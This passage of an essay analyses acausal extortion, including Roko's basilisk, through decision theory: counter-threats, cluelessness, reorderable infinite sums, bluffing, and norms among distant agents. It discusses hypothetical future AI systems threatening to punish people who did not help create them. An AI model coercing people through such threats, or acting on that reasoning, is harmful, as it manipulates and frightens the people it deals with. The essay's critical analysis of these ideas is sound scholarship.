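where f is what a person would give up in this life by believing. Since H is so large, f / H is practically zero, and the more probable god wins. If p is 0.00002 and q is 0.00001, one should believe.

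Threatened harms are finite to begin with, so the corresponding condition is simple. Suppose that threats of weight w and harm h oppose refusing A, threats of weight w′ and harm h′ oppose performing it, and all the threateners are reliable. The target has reason to perform A only if

w × h − w′ × h′ > c

For a threat and a counter-threat to cancel exactly, the threatener's weight multiplied by the threatened harm must be equal on both sides. A counter-threatener with half the weight can therefore cancel a threat by threatening twice the harm. If a side has several threateners, the target adds their products.

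In the running example, an equal counter-threat reduces the net incentive to zero, but one with half the weight leaves about 4.5, so the engraver should still obey. Refusing becomes the better choice only when the counter-weight reaches about 89% of the original weight. That allows a difference in description length of less than a fifth of a bit. The two sides must match even more closely when both threaten greater harm:

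| Harm threatened on each side | Net incentive without a counter-threat | Counter-weight needed, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 9.1 | 89% |
| 10^14 | 91 | 98.9% |
| 10^16 | 9,100 | 99.989% |
| 10^20 | 91 million | 99.9999989% |

At a harm of 10^20, the engraver would have to obey if the original threatener were more probable by one part in 50 million. It would have an equally strong reason to refuse if the counter-threatener were more probable by that amount. Anyone who relies on cancellation therefore needs a reason to think the two sides are equal, not just roughly similar.

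### Not knowing what is demanded

The usual reason for expecting threats and counter-threats to have equal weight is that the target has no idea what a distant agent would want. It thought of a threatener that demands plates only because the example started there, and it could as easily have thought of one that forbids them.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines similar reasoning in *Cluelessness*, a paper on how anyone can judge an act by its consequences when most of them are unforeseeable. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which affects who meets whom and which children they conceive. Over the centuries, these effects will almost certainly outweigh the help itself. Greaves argues that the good and bad effects do not cancel. The sum of many independent gains and losses is a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the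 number of steps.

The effects of an act can cancel in expectation even though its actual effects do not. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might leaving her at the kerb. For every story in which helping has this result, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. If we give both stories in each pair equal credence, the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

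Threats have the same structure. Suppose 10,000 threateners each carry one unit of weight with the engraver, and each is equally likely to demand or forbid the plate. The two sides will differ by about 80 units on average. But as long as the engraver does not know which side is larger, the net incentive is zero and it should keep its metal.

This protection depends on the engraver's ignorance. An ideal agent that could compute its prior would know the weight of every threatener and could add them up. The total would be exactly zero only by coincidence, so the agent would have some reason to perform or avoid almost any act. About half the time, the balance would favour making the plate. Symmetry therefore protects people much better than it protects the idealised agent the argument was originally about.

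The reasoning also requires a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. James Lenman objected that no such principle is true, because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you might give red a probability of one half because the book is either red or not, or one tenth because you have listed ten possible colours.

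A similar problem affects the engraver. Suppose the threateners who care about plates have a combined weight of 2^-39, and each threatens a harm of 10^13. If half the weight goes to those who demand plates and half to those who forbid them, the net incentive is zero. But suppose the engraver lists three motives a threatener might have: wanting plates as monuments, wanting them as records, and wanting none to exist. If each motive gets a third of the weight and one plate would satisfy the first two groups, the net incentive is about 6.1 in favor of making the plate, so the engraver should make it.

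Greaves accepts that an unrestricted principle of indifference is false, but she thinks some uses of it are justified. Medical researchers rely on something like it when they start from a prior that favours no result, and few people reject medical advice for that reason. Nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but she thinks it clearly applies to the paired stories about the old lady. The engraver can pair threateners in the same way, by taking any description of one and replacing "make the plate" with "do not make the plate". The list of three motives breaks this pairing because it divides one side more finely than the other.

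The reply that threats and counter-threats cancel out works if all the engraver can do is swap their demands. If the engraver knows anything about why an agent would want plates, a threat and its counter-threat may not be equally plausible.

### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves distinguishes simple cluelessness, in which every story has an exact counterpart, from complex cluelessness. In a complex case, there are reasons to think one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be better and different reasons to think the other's would, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

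Her example is a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Good evidence shows that the nets save children from malaria. Saving children also affects population size, and that effect could matter more than the lives saved. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetric, so their being inconclusive doesn't justify giving each side a probability of one half.

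A target deciding about something more interesting than a metal plate may be in this position. Suppose it could preserve a detailed record of its civilization. Distant agents curious about other minds might want the record to exist, while others might want it destroyed because somebody could use it to imitate or manipulate the people it describes. Both motives make sense, but nobody has any idea how common either is among powerful agents or how many of them would make threats.

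Duncan's own defence of unbelief similarly concludes that the wager fails because its result is indeterminate. He allows that scripture is weak evidence for a god who favours Christians, while no scripture supports a god who favours sceptics. However, he thinks it is immoral to save people only if they hold certain beliefs, though less so if the policy rewards them for respecting a lack of evidence. This makes the sceptics' god somewhat more plausible. Since he considers both gods extremely improbable, their probabilities differ by at most a tiny fraction of a percentage point. He doubts that anyone can estimate probabilities finely enough to say which is larger, but he does not claim that they are equal.

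Imprecise credences are one way to describe such uncertainty. The target has a set of probability functions rather than a single one, and the set contains every function that its evidence does not rule out. Suppose the engraver gives the threats on each side a weight anywhere from 2^-42 to 2^-38, with a harm of 10^13 units. The expected harm from each side is then between 2.3 and 36.4 units, and the net incentive is anywhere from −34.1 to 34.1. The engraver should make the plate according to some functions in the set but not others.

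What the engraver should do then depends on the rule for acting on imprecise credences. A permissive rule allows any act that is best according to at least one function in the set, so the engraver may either obey or refuse. A cautious rule picks the act with the smaller worst expected loss. That loss is 36.4 units for refusing and 37.4 for obeying, which adds the cost of the plate, so under this rule the engraver should refuse.

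Greaves takes seriously the more orthodox reply that a rational agent always has precise credences. Each engraver would then act on its own estimates, and two engravers with the same evidence could reasonably reach opposite decisions. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her optimism about the simple cases, arguing that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

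Complex cluelessness leaves premise 4 unsupported, since anyone who wants the engraver to obey must show that the net incentive exceeds one unit. But an uncertainty of 34 units in either direction also outweighs any ordinary reason for making a plate, such as a customer who will pay two units for it. If the engraver takes these threats into account, it may be unable to justify even its daily work. This problem comes from combining large harms with weights that nobody can estimate, so limiting how much any harm can count would reduce it. With a bound of 10^9, the same weights leave an uncertainty of about 0.003 units.

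### What might break the symmetry

A defender of premise 4 needs a reason to expect more threats on one side than on the other. The most common suggestion concerns acts that help create an agent, since an agent usually has some interest in having been created, whatever else it wants. In Roko's argument, the target can therefore predict that a future AI system would want help with its own creation, but has no comparable reason to expect a demand not to help.

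The target is trying to predict the preferences an agent would have once created, so the reply that nonexistent things cannot want anything misses the point. A better reply is that an agent whose existence depends on the target's help cannot harm a target that refuses, because the agent will then never exist, so r is zero for that agent. The threat requires an agent that will exist anyway but would have preferred to exist sooner or with more certainty. The less it needed the target's help, the less it would care about having received it.

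Two possible AI systems that would compete for the same resources each have an interest in being created and in preventing the other's creation. But a rival's threat cancels the other's only if the rival would punish help given to its competitor. If it would punish only those who failed to help it, a target that helped neither would face both threats, and helping one would still remove one of them. Rivalry gives an agent some motive to punish help for its competitors, but the target cannot tell whether that motive is as strong as the agent's interest in being created. This asymmetry therefore remains, though weaker, and only for acts that help to create agents, so it gives the engraver no reason to make a plate.

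Another possible asymmetry is that some demands are simpler than others. A prior that favours short descriptions gives more weight to demands that are easy to state. Conspicuous demands may also be more common, because agents who cannot communicate have to guess what others will expect of them. A well-known argument for obeying a particular kind of threatener could make that threatener's demand conspicuous.

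But the description of an agent that forbids plates has to specify plates as precisely as the description of one that demands them, so whatever makes the act simple or conspicuous raises the weight of both. The two descriptions differ only in whether the agent punishes making the plate or not making it, and in most programming languages this might add one bit to one of them or nothing at all. Even one bit matters, because the engraver should obey if the counter-threatener takes one bit more to describe than the threatener and refuse if it takes one bit less. Which description is longer depends on the arbitrary choice of programming language.

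An agent that opposes threats in general does not have to specify plates, digits or any other demand, so some people think that simplicity favours refusal. If this saved three bits, the general opponent would have eight times the weight of the plate threatener, and obeying would be worse than refusing by about 65 units, including the cost of the plate. But an agent that punishes anyone who refuses threats in general has a description about as short, so the target has to appeal to motives to prefer the first agent. Many agents with different goals could benefit from a world without threats, so they might be able to form a larger coalition than threateners could. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how such agents behave and does not follow from the length of their descriptions.

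The last asymmetry depends on what powerful agents tend to value. Agents with very different goals often want some of the same things, such as resources, information and their own survival, because these are useful for almost any purpose. If evolution or competition produces most powerful agents, it may also make some final goals more common than others. A slight majority would be enough to justify obeying. If the threateners who care about plates have a combined weight of 2^-39 and threaten a harm of 10^13, the engraver should obey once those who demand plates hold just under 53% of that weight.

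However, agents who want the same things are often in conflict. Two agents who both want resources will disagree about which of them the target should help. Shared interests count in favour of an act only if it is useful to most of the powerful agents at once. Such acts may exist, and discussions of acausal trade often suggest treating weaker agents well. But demanding an act of this kind is very different from demanding the arbitrary sacrifices that make the argument alarming, and agents who gain from general cooperation may prefer trades to threats.

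The target also has to know what the common values are. It can make reasonable guesses about agents much like those it has encountered, such as other civilizations that evolved under similar conditions. Its guesses get worse as the agents get stranger, and a broad prior includes very strange ones. Considering only the familiar kinds would be the same kind of restriction as admitting only "genuine" gods to Pascal's wager. Ignoring the strange agents is easier to defend if the target judges that their demands are symmetrical, because symmetrical demands cancel and omitting them doesn't change the sum.

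### Sums that have no definite total

So far, the totals on each side have been finite. With infinitely many threateners, the target may be unable to tell whether the sides are equal, even if it knows every weight and every harm.

Suppose that the threateners are numbered and that threatener n matters to the engraver by 1/n units. The odd-numbered ones demand a plate and the even-numbered ones forbid it. Adding them in numerical order gives

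1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

which approaches about 0.69. This is less than the plate costs, so the engraver should refuse. But suppose it counts two threateners who demand plates for every one who forbids them:

1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …

Every threatener still appears exactly once, but the total is now about 1.04, so the engraver should obey. The order matters because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. One can therefore make the series converge to any number by choosing how many terms to take from one side before switching to the other.

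The same series appears in the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described in 2004. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n / n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The chance of stopping on toss n is 1/2^n, so each possible result adds 1/n dollars to the expected value or subtracts 1/n dollars from it. Nover and Hájek argued that standard decision theory does not determine what the game is worth. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) replies that the problem is that the theory gives several conflicting answers, and that the theory is right to be sensitive to the order of the terms.

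An order may be defensible for a game in which the tosses happen one after another, but threateners in unconnected regions do not come in any order. The engraver could list them by description length, but the list would depend on the choice of programming language. It could instead start with the smallest harms and work upwards, as some philosophers have proposed for games like this one. That avoids the dependence, but it is unclear why a target should count small harms first when it is going to count them all.

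Even perfect symmetry does not guarantee a total of zero. Suppose there are infinitely many pairs of threateners, and in each pair one contributes 9.1 units in favour of the plate and the other contributes 9.1 against it. Their weights can still add up to less than one if the harms grow as the weights shrink. Adding up each pair first gives a total of zero. But the engraver could set aside one threatener that demands a plate and pair each remaining threatener with an opponent. Every pair again gives zero, and the one left over makes the total 9.1. De Blanc's theorems imply that a target with a universal prior and unbounded computable utility must expect sums at least this poorly behaved.

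With bounded utility, the total doesn't depend on the order of the terms. If no harm counts for more than M and the weights add up to at most one, the absolute values of the terms add up to at most M, so every order gives the same total. Cancellation therefore gives a definite answer only when something already limits the weighted harms. A target with bounded utility may have little need for cancellation, because the bound might be low enough to make the threats negligible anyway.

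### Harm whichever way the target chooses

Some people who worry about acausal threats are not reassured by cancellation even when it works. When the engraver faces both the plate threatener and an equal counter-threatener, it expects to lose 9.1 units by refusing and 10.1 by making the plate. The counter-threat has removed the engraver's reason to obey, but the engraver now expects to lose at least 9.1 units whatever it does.

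The objection is right about the expected loss, but premise 4 is about the difference between the two options. A loss that the engraver cannot avoid may be a reason for regret, but it is no reason to make a plate. The objection also counts only agents who do harm. If the prior includes an agent that would harm the engraver for refusing, it includes one that would reward the engraver for refusing too. Rewards enter the calculation in the same way as harms, as this example shows for four agents that each have a weight of 2^-40 and control 10^13 units:

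| What the agent does | Engraver refuses | Engraver makes the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Harms those who refuse | −9.1 | 0 |
| Harms those who make a plate | 0 | −9.1 |
| Rewards those who refuse | +9.1 | 0 |
| Rewards those who make a plate | 0 | +9.1 |
| Total, with the cost of the plate | 0 | −1 |

The expected loss from refusing is now zero. Other agents would help or harm the engraver regardless of what it did, like the machines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes that give everyone infinite pleasure whatever they believe. These agents change how well the engraver can expect things to go, but by the same amount whether it complies or refuses.

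Agents who are indifferent to plates add nothing to the threats or the counter-threats, but any weight they receive leaves less for agents who do care, because the weights in a prior add up to at most one. The threatener's weight of 2^-40 already reflects this, so reducing it again would count the same fact twice.

The claim sometimes made that agents have a two-thirds chance of doing the target no harm depends on dividing the possibilities into agents that are good, bad or neutral towards it, and ignores how much good or harm each agent would do. The target may have no strong reason to expect rewards and harms to balance. Its worst possible losses might be much larger than its best possible gains, which would make its prospects bad on the whole. But agents who benefit from trade have a motive to offer rewards, and targets have a motive to be open to them. Whether the engraver's overall prospects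 are good or bad, it should refuse if the two columns differ by less than the cost of the plate.

Some who make the objection fear instead that understanding acausal threats exposes them to harm that an ignorant person would escape, because nobody would bother to threaten someone who could not respond. Here A is avoiding the subject, and agents who would punish ignorance do not obviously cancel out those who would exploit understanding. But this fear assumes that threateners choose targets by their likely response. If so, a target that understands a threat and would refuse it may be no more attractive than one that has never heard of it, while a target that gives in could attract rival threateners.

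## How the target's response changes the number of threateners

If threateners choose targets by how the targets are likely to respond, a target's own policy partly determines how many threats it faces. So far, the engraver has given the plate threatener the same weight, 2^-40, whether the engraver obeys or refuses, as premise 5 allows. Whether that is right depends on why the threatener makes threats.

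A *strategic threatener* threatens because it expects to gain, and would use its resources elsewhere if it expected every target to refuse. An *unconditional threatener* would punish refusal even if it knew nobody would obey. It may value punishment for its own sake, or it may have bound itself to punish without considering how targets would respond. A world can also punish refusal without containing any agent who wants obedience, as the environment behind Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior does. The target's policy affects only the weight of the strategic threateners.

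If every strategic threatener would foresee the engraver's refusal and so not threaten it, the expected harm from refusing is only the part of the 9.1 units that comes from unconditional threateners. The engraver should then refuse if unconditional threateners make up less than 11% of the weight. The argument for obeying can therefore fail even if premise 5 is partly true. If the threatened harm were 10^14, the unconditional share would have to be below 1.1% for refusing to be the better choice.

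### When a threat pays

Suppose a threatener gains 10 units of its own utility if the target obeys. It pays 1 unit to set up the threat and another 4 to carry it out if the target refuses. If the target obeys with probability p, the threatener's expected profit is

10p − 1 − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 5

so threatening pays only if p is above 5/14, or about 36%.

This assumes that the threatener knows the target exists. A distant threatener has to multiply its gain by q, the chance that such a target exists. It must act without finding out, so it still uses all the resources needed to set up the threat, and to punish whenever it predicts a refusal. Its expected net gain is then 10pq − 1 − 4(1 − p), so the threat is worth making only if p is above 5/(4 + 10q).

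| Chance that the target exists | Chance of obedience needed for a profit |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 36% |
| 1/2 | More than 56% |
| 1/4 | More than 77% |
| 1/10 | Even certain obedience only breaks even |
| 2^-20 | Even certain obedience brings a loss |

At 2^-20, certain obedience is worth about 0.00001 units to the threatener, which has already spent a whole unit on the threat.

A larger gain would change the answer. If a plate were worth 10 million units to the threatener, a 2^-20 chance of getting it would give an expected gain of about 9.5 units, and a target sure to obey would be worth threatening. But the threatener would then multiply a tiny probability by a large stake, as the engraver does, so the objections to premise 3 would apply to its reasoning too. A threatener with a low enough bound on its utility would not threaten remote targets.

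One threat can also cover many kinds of target. If a million kinds each have a one-in-a-million chance of existing, the threatener can expect about one of them to exist, and it may need to set up the threat only once. The plate threatener accepts plates from anyone able to engrave them, so its threat may cover many kinds of target in this way.

### What distant agents can know

Doubt about whether the other side exists can reduce acausal dealings more than proportionally. Armstrong showed this for a trade between two agents who can each give up some utility to raise the other's. Once an agent has given x units, it loses its own utility at a rate of x per further unit given. If both certainly exist, each gives one unit, loses 1/2 and gains 1/2 overall. If each thinks the other exists with probability q, it gives only q units, because beyond that point it would lose more than it expects to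 get back. Each loses q²/2 and expects to receive q² (q units with probability q), so the net gain is q²/2. Halving q cuts the gain to a quarter. This is Armstrong's double decrease, in which partners are less likely to exist and those who do exist give less.

Threats have a similar feedback. In the model with a known target, if 40% of targets obey, a threat has an expected profit of 0.6 units. If only 35% obey, it loses 0.1 units on average, so strategic threateners stop. The targets who would still obey then face no strategic threats. More obedience can also make threats profitable, and the additional threats then give targets more reason to obey.

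Armstrong also pointed out that agents in disconnected regions know nothing about each other as individuals. They may be able to estimate statistically how often life evolves and what it tends to want, but an unusual agent cannot tell them it exists. He imagined a population of people with the same values who put one person in charge of all their resources. If that person happens to reason differently from everyone else, purely by coincidence, distant agents will not have allowed for it. The person can then abandon the population's acausal trades without changing what the trading partners do. The population cannot plan to exploit this, because deliberately choosing such a person would make the choice less surprising.

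This ignorance partly protects an unusual target. A threatener has little reason to prepare a demand for a kind of agent it expects almost never to exist, and for similar reasons simulators may fail to reproduce that agent accurately.

But an unusual refuser does little to deter threats against others like it. If 90% of engravers obey, threatening a known engraver brings an expected profit of 7.6 units, and one engraver's private decision to refuse hardly changes that. If the threatener can predict individuals, this engraver suffers for refusing. If it can predict only how engravers behave in general, the harm does not depend on this engraver's choice, so r equals k and the net incentive is zero. Refusal deters threats best when many targets reason alike, because an updateless agent can then treat its policy as the policy of all of them.

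### Punishment that nobody can check

Ellsberg (1968) observed in his lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener. Shavell and Spier (2002) reached a similar conclusion from a formal model in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*. In their model, a threatener cannot extract any payment if it cannot bind itself in advance and would lose by carrying out the threat. A threat may still succeed if the threatener would benefit from carrying it out.

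An acausal threatener has another reason not to punish, since the target will never know whether it did. A bluffer spends 1 unit setting up the threat and never spends the other 4 on punishment, so its expected profit is 10p − 1. It breaks even at a 10% chance of obedience, and at any chance below 100% it does better than a threatener that punishes. A target that works this out should expect a bluff, so its estimate of r falls towards zero and it has no reason to obey.

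To avoid this, the threatener needs the target to know that it is not bluffing. In the 2014 comments that *Roko's basilisk* quotes, Yudkowsky granted that two AI systems might rule out a similar bluff in a prisoner's dilemma if they knew each other well enough and badly wanted to cooperate. But the target of extortion gains nothing from understanding the threatener that well, and he saw no reason why it would make the effort just to give the threatener a motive to follow through.

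A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why the target would need such detailed knowledge. If punishing refusers made obedience even slightly more likely, a threatener might think the punishment worth carrying out.

The threatener gains from punishing only if targets are more likely to obey a real punisher than a bluffer. A target with a rough model cannot tell the two apart, so it is equally likely to obey either. It may be frightened enough to obey, but then the threatener gets what it wants without punishing anyone. Even a target that can partly tell them apart may not respond strongly enough to make punishing worthwhile. If half of all targets would obey a bluffer, punishing is worthwhile only if it raises obedience above 9/14, or about 64%. If it raised obedience by only one percentage point, the threatener would gain 0.1 units from the extra obedience and lose about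 2 by punishing.

This answer is weaker when the threatener loses little by punishing compared with what it gains from obedience. If obedience were worth 10,000 units instead of 10, punishing would be worthwhile once it raised obedience by about 0.02 percentage points. The critic then has to claim that the target responds almost identically to a real punisher and a bluffer. That is plausible for a person who vaguely imagines a powerful agent, but much less so for a target that can prove things about the threatener's program.

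### Rivals attracted by obedience

Giving in to an ordinary threat encourages others to make threats, while *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that striking a bargain encourages them to offer trades. Among people, giving in usually has this effect because others hear about it. Distant threateners can't hear about it, so they have to predict the target's policy. If they can predict that the target would obey, they have a motive to threaten it even before it has obeyed anyone.

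Suppose a target is willing to obey demands that each take one unit from it, but can obey only 20. Threateners know that the target exists but not which demands it will choose to obey. If there are 20 threateners, each is certain to succeed and makes a profit of 9 units. This profit attracts more threateners until there are 56, when the chance of success has fallen to 5/14 and another threat would no longer be profitable. The target obeys 20 of them, and the other 36 carry out their threats. If they had all expected the target to refuse, none would have threatened it.

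*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a more aggressive version called a threat auction, in which extortionists outbid each other by threatening greater harm. It tentatively concludes that these auctions do not work very well, because a target facing many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

The problem disappears if one act would satisfy everybody, as when all 56 want the same plate. The target could also limit its losses by obeying only agents who want plates, since agents who want other things could not gain by threatening it. But the argument for obeying applies to any act, not just those involving plates, if the net incentive exceeds what the target would lose by doing it. A target that accepted the argument in general would therefore be vulnerable to every threatener that could make its demand small enough and its threat large enough.

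### Norms among distant agents

Strategic threateners may also worry about how agents other than the target would respond. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that norms many distant agents would endorse matter more than dealings between individual pairs. He argued that a civilization should consider what such agents broadly value or tolerate, instead of fixating on one possible partner who might treat it badly. Many of these agents could reward a civilization for producing something widely valued, and they could discourage behaviour they disliked by refusing certain kinds of trade.

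Critch thinks the most likely norms concern boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home. On a larger scale, a civilization should not send copies of itself into another's region without some form of consent. He compares reasoning about such norms to moral philosophy and expects it to take much less computation than having civilizations simulate each other.

If most agents shunned extortionists, a strategic threatener would have to weigh lost trade against its gains from extortion. In the model, a loss of more than 9 units would make a threat unprofitable even against a known target certain to obey. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might also hold back, reasoning that it was once as likely to end up a target as a threatener. If its decision is linked closely enough to those of others, it might give up extortion even where it would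 profit.

Critch writes that he has proved theorems relevant to whether acausal trade is feasible. The theorems are narrower than his claims about norms. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. A program called FairBot looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch proved that two FairBots cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, although they might seem bound to wait for each other and then defect. The result extends to other pairs of programs that cooperate whenever they find such a proof, even if their code is quite different.

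*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* extends this kind of cooperation to groups, using a lemma by James Payor. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates, and let ☐x mean that x is provable. The lemma states that if one can prove

☐(☐x → x) → x

then one can prove x. The proof is short:

1. By ordinary logic, x implies (☐x → x).
2. So if x is provable, (☐x → x) is provable too. That is, ☐x → ☐(☐x → x).
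3. Combining this with the assumption gives ☐x → x.
4. Since step 3 is now proved, ☐(☐x → x) holds.
5. The assumption then gives x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads (☐x → x) as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that it cooperates if it verifiably cooperates. The lemma then implies that a group will cooperate if its members cooperate once they have verified that it is trustworthy.

Neither theorem is about threats or distant civilizations. The lemma holds for any statement x, so a group of threateners could use it to coordinate a joint threat as easily as their potential victims could use it to coordinate a refusal. It is conjecture that distant agents would settle on norms, that the norms would protect boundaries, and that they would make extortion rare. Critch himself strongly suspects that such norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

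In the comments on Critch's essay, one reader asked why civilizations would adopt norms instead of merging their values into a single utility function. Critch replied that merging leaves an agent vulnerable, since a partner might have exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share, so agents would need norms about whether and how to merge. The same reader suspected that most distant agents might be AI systems that other civilizations had created by accident, which would make their norms even harder to predict. Another reader found none of the arguments for the essay's main thesis persuasive. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* recommends Critch's view to anxious readers but also calls the matter unsettled.

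### Threateners that refusal does not deter

Refusal deters a threatener only if the threatener takes it into account. *The Blackmail Equation*, an account of a model by Yudkowsky, shows what can happen when it does not. A baron and a countess share a secret, and each would lose 100 units if he revealed it. He wants her to pay him 10 units. He considers four tactics, and assumes each time that she knows his tactic and treats it as fixed:

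| Baron's tactic | Countess's best response | Baron's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent whatever she does | Refuse | 0 |
| Reveal the secret whatever she does | Refuse | −100 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Refuse | 0 |
| Reveal it only if she refuses | Pay | 10 |

He therefore chooses the last tactic, and she pays. Revealing the secret would be bad for him, but that does not deter him, because he expects never to have to do it. He could commit to something far worse for himself and the result would be the same.

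The baron wins because the countess responds to his policy and he does not have to respond to hers. If she were committed to refusing and he treated that as fixed, his best response would be to stay silent. They cannot both have this advantage. One commenter concluded that whoever commits first wins. Another objected that there is no "first", since an agent's source code already determines what it will do, and committing only reveals this to others.

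For agents in disconnected regions, the order in time matters little, but it matters whether the threatener considers the target's policy before fixing its own. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage here, because the better predictor can see the worse one's commitments and has to adapt to them. An engraver that cannot model distant agents might therefore deter those that can model it. But it would not deter a threatener that commits without considering the engraver's policy, since that threatener does not adapt to it.

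Such a threatener may still have committed strategically, because it expected most targets to obey. In that case, widespread refusal would have made the commitment less attractive. If it never considered how targets would respond, it will lose 5 units whenever one refuses, and agents like it should do badly wherever they have to compete for resources. But the universal prior gives more weight to agents with shorter descriptions, whether or not their strategies succeed. An agent that punishes everyone who fails to make a plate may take fewer bits to describe than one that first works out whether the threat would benefit it.

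Another comment on *The Blackmail Equation* proposed a more selective policy. The countess would give in only to agents who would threaten her even if she were certain to refuse, and only if nobody had made them that way to exploit her exception. Strategic threateners would then have no reason to become unconditional ones. But the engraver would have to know how each threatener acquired its policy, and every threatener that wanted a plate would benefit from appearing to have always had that policy.

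Suppose the engraver refuses and every strategic threatener leaves it alone, but unconditional threateners hold a sixteenth of the original weight, or 2^-44. A harm of 10^13 then contributes about 0.57 units to the net incentive, and the engraver can keep its metal. A harm of 10^14 contributes about 5.7 units, so the engraver has reason to make the plate unless counter-threats offset the incentive or its utility function limits how much the harm can count.
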